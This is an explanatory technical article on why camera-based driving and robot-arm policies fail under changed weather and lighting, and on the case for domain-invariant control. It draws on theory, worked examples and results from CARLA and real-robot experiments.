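# How learned driving and robot policies generalise across weather and lighting, and the case for domain-invariant control

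## What changes and what stays fixed when the weather or the light changes

Many automated cars and robot arms use a neural network that has learned to turn camera images into movement. Engineers call such a mapping from sensor input to action a policy. A learned policy can work well in the light and weather of its training data but fail when rain, dusk or a different lamp changes the image, even though the car or arm still responds to commands as before. Machine learning researchers study this failure as a problem of generalisation. One proposed remedy is a domain-invariant policy, which acts the same way in the same situation whatever the weather or lighting.

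A car entering a gentle bend at moderate speed needs the same steering angle to stay in its lane at noon, at sunset and in rain, provided that the tyres grip and the lane markings stay visible. The camera images, however, differ in nearly every pixel. At noon the asphalt is pale and the markings stand out in white. At sunset the sun flares in the lens, the colours turn orange and the shadows of trees lie across the lane. In rain the road darkens and reflects the sky.

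The policy's observation is the camera image and any other sensor readings. The state is the set of facts that matter for the task, such as the car's position in the lane, its speed and the curve of the road. A condition is one setting of weather, light and similar factors, which the technical literature usually calls a domain. The policy has to act well in the current state, but it receives only the observation.

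Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the network copies the recorded actions of an expert, usually a human driver or a person steering the robot by remote control. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts to favour those that earn more of a numerical reward. Neither method labels which parts of the image matter. How the policy is tested is also important. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine which images it receives next, so a small steering error moves the car and changes the next image. Tests on recorded data don't include this effect.

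### The decision problem behind the pictures

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p(s' | s, a) giving the probability of the next state s' after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The rule p is the task dynamics. For the car on the bend, it describes how far a turn of the wheel moves the car across the lane in the next fraction of a second. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

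A car that steers by camera does not fit this model directly, because it receives images rather than states. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name block MDP for a version that does fit. The paper studied exploration, meaning how a learner can find its way to every state when it sees only rich observations such as images. In a block MDP, a hidden state s produces an observation x with probability q(x | s), and each observation can come from only one state. The set of all possible images therefore splits into separate blocks, one for each state, and a decoding function f maps every image back to its state. Du and colleagues point out that the images themselves then behave as Markov states. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner with a good decoder faces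 a problem with only as many states as there are hidden ones, however many images are possible.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to changing conditions. It considers a family of environments that share the same hidden states, actions, dynamics and reward, and differ only in how a state produces an observation. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) represents the observation as x(s, b), where s is the hidden state and b is an environmental factor such as lighting or background. We call b the nuisance factor, because it changes the observation but not the right action or how the world responds to that action. The nuisance factor changes over time, as when clouds drift or the sun sets, according to a rule u(b' | b) that may differ between conditions but doesn't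 depend on what the car does.

That separate rule matters because the light now is a good guide to the light a second from now, unlike random noise drawn afresh for each frame. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a walker beside a pond, whose view contains ducks, swaying trees and shifting sunlight. Each of these follows its own course over time, regardless of where the walker steps.

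The model asks for four things:

- The states and the available actions are the same in every condition.
- The dynamics p(s' | s, a) do not contain b.
- The reward r(s, a) does not contain b.
- Each observation identifies one state, across all conditions taken together.

The last requirement applies across conditions as well as within each one. Noon pictures must be unambiguous among themselves, as must dusk pictures, but Zhang and colleagues also require that a picture of one state under one condition never match a picture of a different state under another. For a moving car, a single frame fails this test anyway because it does not show speed, so researchers commonly treat a short sequence of frames as one observation.

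Drawing the line between s and b requires a judgement about the task. For driving, *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control with visual distractors, assigns vehicles, obstacles and other agents to the state s, and background scenery to b. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) includes lighting, camera position and clutter among the factors that a robot arm's policy should ignore. Darkness is a nuisance factor for steering, but it is part of the state for a system that also has to switch on the headlights.

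### Why a policy can ignore the weather and lose nothing

Under the four assumptions, some policy that takes no account of b is as good as any policy that does. The argument is short.

1. Set the images aside and suppose that a policy could read both s and b. The full state is then the pair (s, b), and it moves to (s', b') with probability p(s' | s, a) × u(b' | b).
2. Now drop b and solve the smaller problem. With finitely many states and actions it has an optimal policy π\*(s). The value V\*(s), the best expected total of discounted reward from state s, satisfies the Bellman equation: V\*(s) is the maximum over actions a of r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s' | s, a) V\*(s'), where the sum runs over s'.
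3. Put V\* into the corresponding equation for the full problem. The future term becomes γ ΣΣ p(s' | s, a) u(b' | b) V\*(s'), summed over both s' and b'. Since V\*(s') does not involve b', and the probabilities u(b' | b) add up to one, the sum over b' drops out and the smaller equation returns. The Bellman equation has only one solution, so V\* is also the best value attainable in the full problem. Knowing b buys nothing.
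4. Bring the images back. The decoding function gives f(x) = s for every image, so the rule π(x) = π\*(f(x)) can run on images alone. It achieves the best possible value in every condition.

The policy in step 4 is domain-invariant, meaning that π(a | x(s, b)) = π(a | x(s, b')) for every action a, state s and pair of nuisance values b and b'. Han and colleagues state that such optimal policies exist for their version of the problem, where the policy also receives a goal. A domain-invariant policy can still be a bad one. For example, a policy that always steers straight ahead is invariant but leaves the road at the first bend.

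The result still holds if some of the assumptions are relaxed. A robot arm's shadow moves with the arm, so b is not always independent of s. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) allows for this case, in which the state affects the visual features but not the reverse. Step 3 still holds, because the probabilities of b' add up to one whatever they depend on. The reward can also depend on the weather, provided the weather enters as a separate term. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats rewards that split into a part the agent can influence and a part that depends only on outside variables. The outside part is the same under every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. For example, a fixed penalty for every rainy minute would lower the scores of rainy trips without changing how the car should drive.

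*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) proves that, when the reward depends only on the state, the value of a policy that ignores the nuisance factor also depends only on the state. Such a policy earns the same expected reward at noon and at dusk from the same starting point. If a policy does worse at dusk in an experiment with the same starting point, either it is responding to the light or one of the assumptions has failed.

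### Six pictures, three correct actions

In a simple example, a car on a straight road can be half a metre left of the lane's centre, on the centre, or half a metre right of it, and the light can be that of noon or dusk.

| Position in the lane (state) | Picture at noon | Picture at dusk | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m left of centre | x1 | x4 | steer right |
| On the centre | x2 | x5 | hold straight |
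| 0.5 m right of centre | x3 | x6 | steer left |

There are six observations and three correct actions. Suppose one steering action moves the car half a metre and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each step on the centre earns a reward of 1, and any other step earns 0. A car that starts on the centre and holds straight collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A car that starts off-centre earns 0 on the first step and then continues from the centre, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. These values are the same in both light columns.

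With three actions and six pictures, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible deterministic policies. Of these, 27 give the same action at noon and at dusk, and exactly one is right for all six pictures. Even perfect training on noon alone determines the actions only for x1, x2 and x3. That leaves 27 ways to assign actions to the dusk pictures, 26 of which are wrong for at least one dusk picture. All 27 resulting policies have the same noon score, so that score can't be used to identify the right one.

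Suppose the trained network steers straight ahead for every dusk picture. Starting from the centre of the lane, it scores the full 10. Starting from the left, it never returns to the centre and scores 0, compared with 9 at noon. The generalisation gap is performance in training conditions minus performance in new ones, so it is 9 for the left start and 0 for the centre start. A dusk test that always started in the centre would miss the fault.

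Visual similarity is a poor guide to whether two states are similar. Between x1 and x2, the lane markings shift only a little to one side, but the policy must respond differently. Between x1 and x4, almost every pixel changes, yet the policy should respond the same way. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023), in *VIBR*, contrast control, where a small visual change can require a very different action, with image classification, where a label such as "dog" still applies after the image is heavily distorted.

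Most such networks have two parts. An encoder compresses the observation into a vector, called the representation, and a smaller part turns that vector into an action. Han and colleagues define a perfectly aligned encoder as one that gives two observations the same representation if and only if they come from the same state. In the example, it would produce exactly three vectors. Without the "only if", an encoder that maps every picture to the same vector would qualify, even though it discards the lane along with the light. Dupuis and colleagues argue for requiring only that the network's output be invariant. The encoder could then keep six different vectors, provided that the later part gives the same output for x1 as for x4. Invariant representations always yield invariant outputs, but outputs can be invariant without them, and this weaker requirement may be easier for a network of limited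 size to meet.

None of this guarantees that training will find the right policy. The proof assumes that a decoding function exists but doesn't provide one. Zhang and colleagues concede that the problem can become arbitrarily difficult if images from different conditions have nothing in common, so they study conditions that overlap in some structured way. Experiments are needed to determine whether noon and dusk overlap enough for a given network and set of training images.

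### Changes of appearance and changes of dynamics

A shift of appearance, such as a sunset or a new lamp over a workbench, changes the images that a state produces but leaves p and r unchanged. A shift of dynamics changes p itself. On an icy bend, for example, the same turn of the wheel moves the car differently, so the best action in a given position may change. Step 3 of the argument then fails because p depends on the weather, and a policy that ignores the ice would be wrong for the same reason.

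Only some models exclude this case. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) rules out any interaction between outside noise and the part of the state that the agent controls, and describes its definition as stricter than an earlier, related one. Results proved under this stricter definition need further argument before they can be applied to a wet road, where the weather affects how the car moves.

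Changes in weather or light can also remove information. If it gets so dark at dusk that x4 and x5 become the same black picture, no function of the picture can return "steer right" for one and "hold straight" for the other. The problem is then only partially observable, and Zhang and colleagues note that learning values from single observations may become ill-posed, since one picture can correspond to several states with different values. Heavy rain can change the scene's appearance, reduce grip and hide the road markings at once, but the case for invariance covers only the change in appearance.

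Methods also differ in what the learner may see beforehand. Domain generalisation, also called zero-shot generalisation, means performing in conditions absent from training without further learning, while domain adaptation uses data from the new condition. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) tests its method directly on unseen backgrounds and contrasts it with an earlier one that needs observations from the target condition during training. Zhu and colleagues use adaptation. They found that their encoder coped with distractions but was not invariant under a large change of scene, so they adjust it with mostly unlabelled images from the new environment and leave the policy unchanged. Adaptation suits a robot that can observe a new warehouse before starting work, but a car entering fog for the first time has to rely on generalisation, at least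 for the first few seconds.

### Why weather and light became the standard example

Weather changes are familiar to everyone, unavoidable for machines that work outdoors, and easy to produce in a simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in the driving simulator CARLA, describes many papers that vary the weather, some of which train in mild presets such as clear or cloudy noon and test in heavy rain or at sunset. The parking study *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) sets its training weather in CARLA with seven numbers, then tests under the same weather, a mild departure from it and a large one. Changing a few numbers while the map, the car and its physics stay fixed alters almost nothing but appearance, which rarely happens with real weather.

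The papers give similar motivations. Zhang and colleagues write that the lighting in a room may change while "the physical dynamics of the environment are still the same". Zhu and colleagues write that shadows and brightness "should not affect reward or physics". In the most recent paper, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues write that "Lighting should not change what a driver does". They gave real road images a night-style edit and found that it moved the plans of all six driving policies they tested further, on average, than erasing a pedestrian did.

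That last sentence is too strong as a claim about people, since careful drivers slow down at night because they see less. It is nearly right for an edited image. Yang and colleagues ran a separate detection program, which found the pedestrian in every original image and in 89.9% of the darkened ones. For about one pedestrian in ten, then, the edit may have hidden something that mattered, and a change of plan is not necessarily a fault in the policy. Light also seems to be a better example than rain. The driving study *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) lists illumination among the main sources of brittleness and describes moderate precipitation alone as "relatively benign".

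## How a changed image becomes a wrong action

Most cameras adjust themselves to the light, so a dimmer room does not always give the policy a dimmer picture. Automatic exposure changes how long the sensor collects light, gain amplifies the sensor's signal, and automatic white balance rescales the colours so that grey surfaces stay grey under different lamps. These adjustments can cancel a change in the light before the image reaches the policy, but they can also alter how a surface looks when the light on it has not changed. For example, when a low sun enters the frame, the camera shortens its exposure and the road comes out darker.

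### Four policies in a dim room

Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured how much of a change in room light reaches a robot's policy. He used an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, with one fixed camera in front and another on the wrist. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four widely used policies on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface). SmolVLA and π0.5 started from large models already trained on images, language and robot actions, while ACT and Diffusion Policy are smaller networks.

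Each policy made ten attempts from ten fixed ball positions at an average of 519 lux. The next morning Cowling switched off the lamps, screened the windows and repeated the attempts at 45 lux, 11.5 times dimmer, for a total of 80 attempts.

| Policy | Successes at 519 lux | Successes at 45 lux | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −10 | −45 to +29 |
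| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −10 | −42 to +24 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +10 | −28 to +45 |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 | −36 to +36 |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 | −2.5 | −23 to +19 |

Cowling estimates a probability of 0.024 that the average drop is 20 points or more, and 0.19 that it is 10 points or more. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. He found no evidence that some policies were more sensitive than others (p = 0.86), but the intervals are so wide that the test would have detected only a very large difference.

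The recorded video explains most of the result. The light at the two camera positions fell more than tenfold, but the average brightness of the images fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Because brightness values in an image file are not proportional to light, these drops correspond to about 7% and 38% less light. Both cameras were on automatic exposure and white balance, which most likely compensated for the rest. The policies never received a dark image, so the experiment can't show whether they would cope with one.

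Cowling had matched the normal session's light level to that of the demonstrations, yet the front camera's images were warmer than the training images and 47% more saturated. The images from the dim session matched the training colours closely. A lux meter could not have revealed this colour difference, so Cowling recommends comparing the test images directly with the training images. He also advises against changing any camera setting between recording and testing, even to correct a mistake, because the correction would also alter the images.

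The study has several weaknesses, most of which Cowling lists. He read the camera settings after the experiment and ran no comparison with the exposure locked, so the role of automatic exposure is an inference. The dim session took place on a different day, and its light differed in colour and direction as well as brightness. The same person placed the ball and scored each attempt, and knew the condition. Ten attempts per condition are also very few. Cowling calculates that a true fall in success from 70% to 40% would reach statistical significance only about 12% of the time with ten attempts per condition, and 72% of the time with forty. Because of an operator's mistake, Diffusion Policy ran its dim session twice, ten minutes apart, and the two runs show how noisy the outcomes are. It succeeded seven times out of ten in both, but the outcomes agreed at only six of the ten positions, about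 as many as chance would produce.

Simulated tests usually change the rendered image directly, and the night-style edit in *Beyond the Leaderboard* changed photographs that a camera had already taken, so automatic exposure could not compensate for either kind of change. This may be one reason why some simulated tests find lighting more damaging than tests on real robots do. Automatic exposure also has physical limits. A long exposure blurs anything that moves, and high gain amplifies noise along with the picture, so a camera on a fast car at night can compensate less than one above a workbench.

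### The marking and the shadow

When a change in weather or lighting does alter the camera image, its effect on the policy's action depends on which image features the policy uses. A shortcut feature correlates with the right action in the training data but doesn't determine it. A small example with two features shows how ordinary training can lead a policy to rely on a shortcut.

Suppose a car is a distance s to the right of the lane's centre, with negative values meaning left. The correct action is −s, a sideways move back to the centre. The encoder outputs two numbers, x1 and x2. The first comes from the lane marking and always equals s. The second comes from the shadow of a roadside barrier and happens to equal s at noon. The policy outputs w1x1 + w2x2, where w1 and w2 are weights.

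On noon data the policy outputs (w1 + w2)s, so it makes no error whenever w1 + w2 = −1. The weights (−1, 0), which use only the marking, meet this condition, as do (0, −1), which use only the shadow, and infinitely many mixtures of the two. The training method determines which of these the policy learns. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Because x1 and x2 are identical at noon, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so training that starts from zero ends at (−1/2, −1/2). This is the minimum-norm fit, which means it has the smallest sum of squared weights of any perfect fit. Its sum is 1/2, compared with 1 for the marking alone.

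At sunset the light comes from the other side and x2 becomes −s. The policy's output is now −s/2 + s/2 = 0, so the car does not steer, wherever it is in the lane. The policy already fits the noon data perfectly, so more noon data would not help. Sunset data would add a second condition, w1 − w2 = −1, and only the weights (−1, 0) satisfy both conditions. A small share of sunset frames is enough in principle, but the smaller the share, the more slowly the policy learns from them. If one frame in a hundred comes from sunset, with the same spread of positions as at noon, gradient descent reduces the sunset error 99 times more slowly than the noon error.

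A stronger shadow makes the error worse. If x2 equals 3s at noon and −3s at sunset, the minimum-norm weights are (−0.1, −0.3), and nine-tenths of the steering at noon comes from the shadow. At sunset the output is +0.8s, which steers the car further from the centre. This fits a general account in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), in which a policy tends to adopt a shortcut when the irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the relevant one, even if the relevant one predicts the action better.

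Real policies are far from linear, but Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced the same kind of failure on a real arm, with camera position as the misleading cue instead of a shadow. They trained π0, a large pretrained robot policy, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the arm carried out the first instruction. The success rate on such swapped pairs was 0.2. It rose to 0.75 after they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. The added demonstrations did not include the swapped pairs, so the improvement suggests that the original pairing caused the failure, although the larger training set may also have helped.

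More varied training data helps only if it breaks the link between each task and the conditions in which it was recorded. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and one policy's success on new combinations of task and position fell to zero. A driving fleet that recorded each route in its own kind of weather would risk the same result.

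Their theory measures the pairing by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two sets of recordings with nothing in common, it equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety within the sets, measured in bits of entropy. If one road is recorded at noon and another at dusk, with four equally likely situations on each, then each road contributes two bits and the light none, so C is 4 and the result is 0.5. This value falls as each road's recordings become more varied, but the light still identifies the road exactly. The light stops identifying the road only if the fleet records some of the same situations in both kinds of light.

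Colour can also act as a shortcut. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with a particular background colour. The policy failed in some tests against the colour associated with the horizontal pull, and the researchers traced these failures to demonstrations of that pull against that colour. After they rebalanced the training data, the policy succeeded 84% of the time.

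### Causal confusion

The image can also contain traces of the driver's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera view includes a dashboard indicator that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A network that copies the driver can fit the recordings by braking whenever the indicator is on. This rule fails on the road because the indicator comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so the network does not brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian. Causal confusion means mistaking a by-product of the expert's action for the cause of that action, and a typical symptom is that extra information makes the policy worse.

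The link between feature and action breaks in the shadow example when the light changes. In the dashboard example, it breaks as soon as the policy takes over from the driver, so the policy can fail even in the same weather as its training data.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. In three video games, it appeared as a number in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted unseen expert actions better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and co-workers in the game GTA V. The policy with access to the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than the one without it, but needed 2.9 interventions on average instead of 1.3 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The difference in collisions is less certain than it looks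 because the counts varied so much.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues separate the observation into factors and train one network while randomly hiding some of them. They then run the policy with different factors hidden and keep the combination that gives the highest reward. This took tens of trial runs in two of the simpler tasks. The method depends on separating the factors cleanly, and they tested it only in simplified settings.

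Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute this diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They point out that the network in these experiments receives all the relevant variables, so no hidden common cause can confuse it. Given unlimited data covering every situation and a sufficiently flexible network, plain copying would find the right policy. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited network, together with covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change once the policy's own actions produce them. They accept that a hidden cause would be a different problem. The remedy depends on the explanation, because the original diagnosis favours hiding misleading features, while theirs favours training on the situations that the policy gets itself into. The shadow example fits either account, since the shadow is a misleading feature and noon recordings don't cover sunset.

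Later work has mostly looked for easier ways to find the misleading features. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat their previous action, which it calls the copycat problem, with a method that needs no trial runs during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state to work out which features to hide, and tests this on two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a person looked. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search into the policy's training. Its image representation has 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, and the policy could use or ignore each one, so trying every combination is infeasible.

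According to *BPP* (2026), adding past observations still often harms robot imitation, and most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation.

### How small errors grow

Recordings of an expert contain few examples of recovery. A good driver seldom drifts towards the kerb, so the network gets little training in steering back. A small steering error can put the car in such a position, where another error is more likely and probably larger.

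Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

Here J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The expert's policy is π\*, and ε is the probability that the learned policy π chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. At each of the T steps, the learned policy has a probability of at most ε of leaving the expert's path for the first time. At worst it never returns and has a cost of 1 at each remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × ε × T.

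With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, which is 20 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound allows an extra cost of 40. If errors did not compound, it would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2.

The figure of 40 is a worst case, and many policies do much better. Ross and colleagues do cite an example with quadratic growth, a prediction task in which each mistake makes all later predictions wrong until another mistake cancels it. Its formula gives about 17.7 mistakes for the same ε and T. The bound can be lower when the policy can recover from mistakes. Spencer and colleagues show that if the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most TCuε, which is 2 for C = 10 and u = 1.

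Weather affects the bound by changing ε, the policy's error rate per step. A value measured at noon does not hold at dusk, and a modest rise makes the bound useless. For a run of 200 steps, T²ε reaches 200 when ε is 0.005, which is already the highest total cost the run can have.

The bound counts each action as right or wrong, but a predicted steering angle almost never equals the driver's exactly, so ε would be close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a more pessimistic result for continuous actions like steering. For some systems, the errors that any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert makes in use exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the system is stable, so that disturbances die away quickly on their own. The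 proof concerns specially constructed hard cases. In the paper's simulations, a diffusion policy, which draws its actions at random from a learned distribution, did better than plain copying, and executing several actions at a time helped further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states can also prevent the exponential growth in error.

### Why errors on recorded data can mispredict driving

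The two kinds of test can give very different results for the car with the barrier's shadow. In this example, a crosswind pushes the car 1 cm to the right at every step, and the expert cancels each push at the next step, so the car is never more than 1 cm from the centre in the expert's recording. The table gives the results for the policy with weights (−1/2, −1/2), including on an overcast day, when the shadow disappears.

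| Light | Shadow reading x2 | Policy's output | Error per step on the expert's recording | Distance from the centre after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | s | −s | 0 cm | 1 cm |
| Overcast | 0 | −s/2 | 0.5 cm | 2 cm |
| Sunset | −s | 0 | 1 cm | 200 cm |

On recorded data, the error at sunset is only twice the error on an overcast day, but in closed loop the car ends up a hundred times further from the centre. With the stronger shadow, the error on recorded data is only 1.8 cm per step, but in closed loop the car is more than two metres off centre after nine steps.

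Comparisons of real driving systems show a similar mismatch. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested both on recordings and in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. The usual measure on recordings is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human drove. Among seven systems, UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score, and the system with the best driving score ranked only fourth by distance. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, which is not significant, but the numbers in their table give a weaker correlation of −0.14.

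Better measures narrow the gap. NAVSIM checks planned paths on recorded scenes for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Across eight systems, its results had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Some rankings still changed: SafeDrive had the best collision score but came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Recorded data can also identify a very weak system. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five driving models and found that the one with the largest error on recordings was also the worst driver, although the one with the smallest error was not the best.

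Compounding is only part of the explanation. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that tests on recordings often penalise a safe alternative to what the human did, and that the other road users don't react to the policy. Closed-loop scores also have weaknesses, because they depend on the simulator's physics, chance events and the controller that converts a planned path into steering. An average distance does not register jumps in the planned path from one frame to the next, which can destabilise that controller, according to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026).

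Wang and colleagues describe an earlier result by Li and co-workers that is the most awkward case for tests of weather and light. A simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no images, matched the best systems on a standard set of recordings. Such a network would show no gap in performance between noon and dusk, because it never uses the camera.

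## What driving experiments have measured

The 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator tested three driving systems in familiar and unfamiliar weather, and later studies have kept much of its experimental design.

### Three systems, two towns and six kinds of weather

In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built three driving systems. In the modular system, a neural network labelled the road, lane markings and obstacles in the camera image, hand-written rules planned a path, and a standard controller steered along it. The second was a single network trained to imitate about 14 hours of human driving. The third was a network trained by reinforcement learning over the equivalent of 12 days of driving.

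All three systems learned in one town and four kinds of weather: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain, and daytime just after rain. The tests added a second town and two new kinds of weather, cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset. There were four tasks, from driving straight ahead to crossing town among cars and pedestrians, with 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and weather set. An episode succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end an episode. The table gives some of the success rates in per cent.

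| System and task | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, crossing town with traffic | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Modular, crossing town with traffic | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Modular, straight ahead | 98 | 100 | 92 | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning, straight ahead | 89 | 86 | 74 | 68 |
| Reinforcement learning, crossing an empty town | 14 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

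The imitation network scored one percentage point lower in new weather and 45 points lower in the new town. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance. With only 25 episodes, each would be worth four points and a score of 83% would be impossible, so the study probably ran 25 episodes in each kind of weather, for a total of 100 in the training weather and 50 in the new weather. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from about 14 points worse in new weather to 12 points better.

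Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town. This fits the barrier's shadow example, in which a few sunset frames ruled out the misleading cue. However, they did not train a system in only one kind of weather, so their results don't measure how much the variety helped. The test weather was also fairly similar to the training weather, which already included both rain and sunset. At the time, CARLA offered only midday and sunset light, so they did not test the systems at night.

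The modular system's success at driving straight ahead in the new town fell from 92% to 50% when the weather was also new. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that its vision network failed systematically in complex weather in the new town, and that its rule-based planner could not find a path without the network's output. Yet the same change of weather raised the system's score for crossing the new town with traffic from 24% to 44%. Its scores on all four tasks in the new town and new weather were between 44% and 50%. These scores would be consistent with a vision network that worked in one of the two new kinds of weather and failed in the other, but the published results don't give separate scores for each.

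The reinforcement learning policy's success rate also fell, from 14% to 2%. This is weak evidence about the effect of weather, because the policy already failed 86% of the time in its training conditions, and on the easiest task it lost only three percentage points. Unlike the imitation network, it trained without data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest this as one reason it generalised poorly.

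Success rates also did not reflect some changes in how the car drove. In the new weather, the imitation network hit another car every 1.86 km on average, compared with every 3.26 km in the training weather. But it hit pedestrians less often, every 11.2 km instead of every 6.35 km.

### Averages that hide a bad kind of weather

*CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used the same towns and training weather for a policy trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In traffic, the policy succeeded 82% of the time in the training conditions, 80% in the new weather and 41% in the new town, much the same pattern as before. The paper also reported navigation success rates separately for five kinds of weather.

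| Weather | Training town (%) | New town (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon | 92 | 95 |
| Moderate rain at noon | 96 | 52 |
| Cloudy sunset | 96 | 85 |
| Wet, cloudy sunset | 64 | 90 |
| Hard rain at sunset | 56 | 5 |

Four of these, all except the wet, cloudy sunset, made up a second set of new weather. The policy scored 87% overall on that set in the training town and 58% in the new town. Neither average shows that the car failed to reach its goal 95% of the time in hard rain at sunset in the new town.

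The policy sometimes did better in unfamiliar weather than in familiar weather. In the new town, it succeeded 95% of the time at cloudy noon, which it had not trained in, and 53% of the time across the four kinds of weather it had trained in. Liang and colleagues say that heavy rain made the road and its surroundings extremely hard to see. In that case the rain hid information as well as changing the scene's appearance. The wet, cloudy sunset is harder to explain, because the policy did better in the new town than in the old one. The new town's routes were shorter, which may have helped.

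Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) introduced a stricter test, NoCrash, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Any collision above a fixed force ends the episode as a failure, and the amount of traffic varies. The four kinds of training weather are similar to those of 2017, and the two new kinds, used only for testing, are sunset after rain and soft rain at sunset. Their network, CILRS, imitated ten hours of driving by a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. It had the following success rates.

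| Traffic | Training town and weather (%) | New weather (%) | New town (%) | New town and new weather (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

In the training town, new weather changed the score by between −6 and +5 points, while dense traffic lowered it by 55 points. On the empty streets of the new town, new weather raised the score from 66% to 90%. Codevilla and colleagues remark that earlier work had already found a new town harder than a new town in new weather. The most likely explanation is that the two new kinds of weather are easier for the network than some of the four old ones. If so, the difference in score between the two weather sets reflects both unfamiliarity and the difficulty of each set, and these effects can cancel out.

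By contrast, one of the older systems in the comparison lost at least 20 points on empty streets when the weather changed, though two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which system it was.

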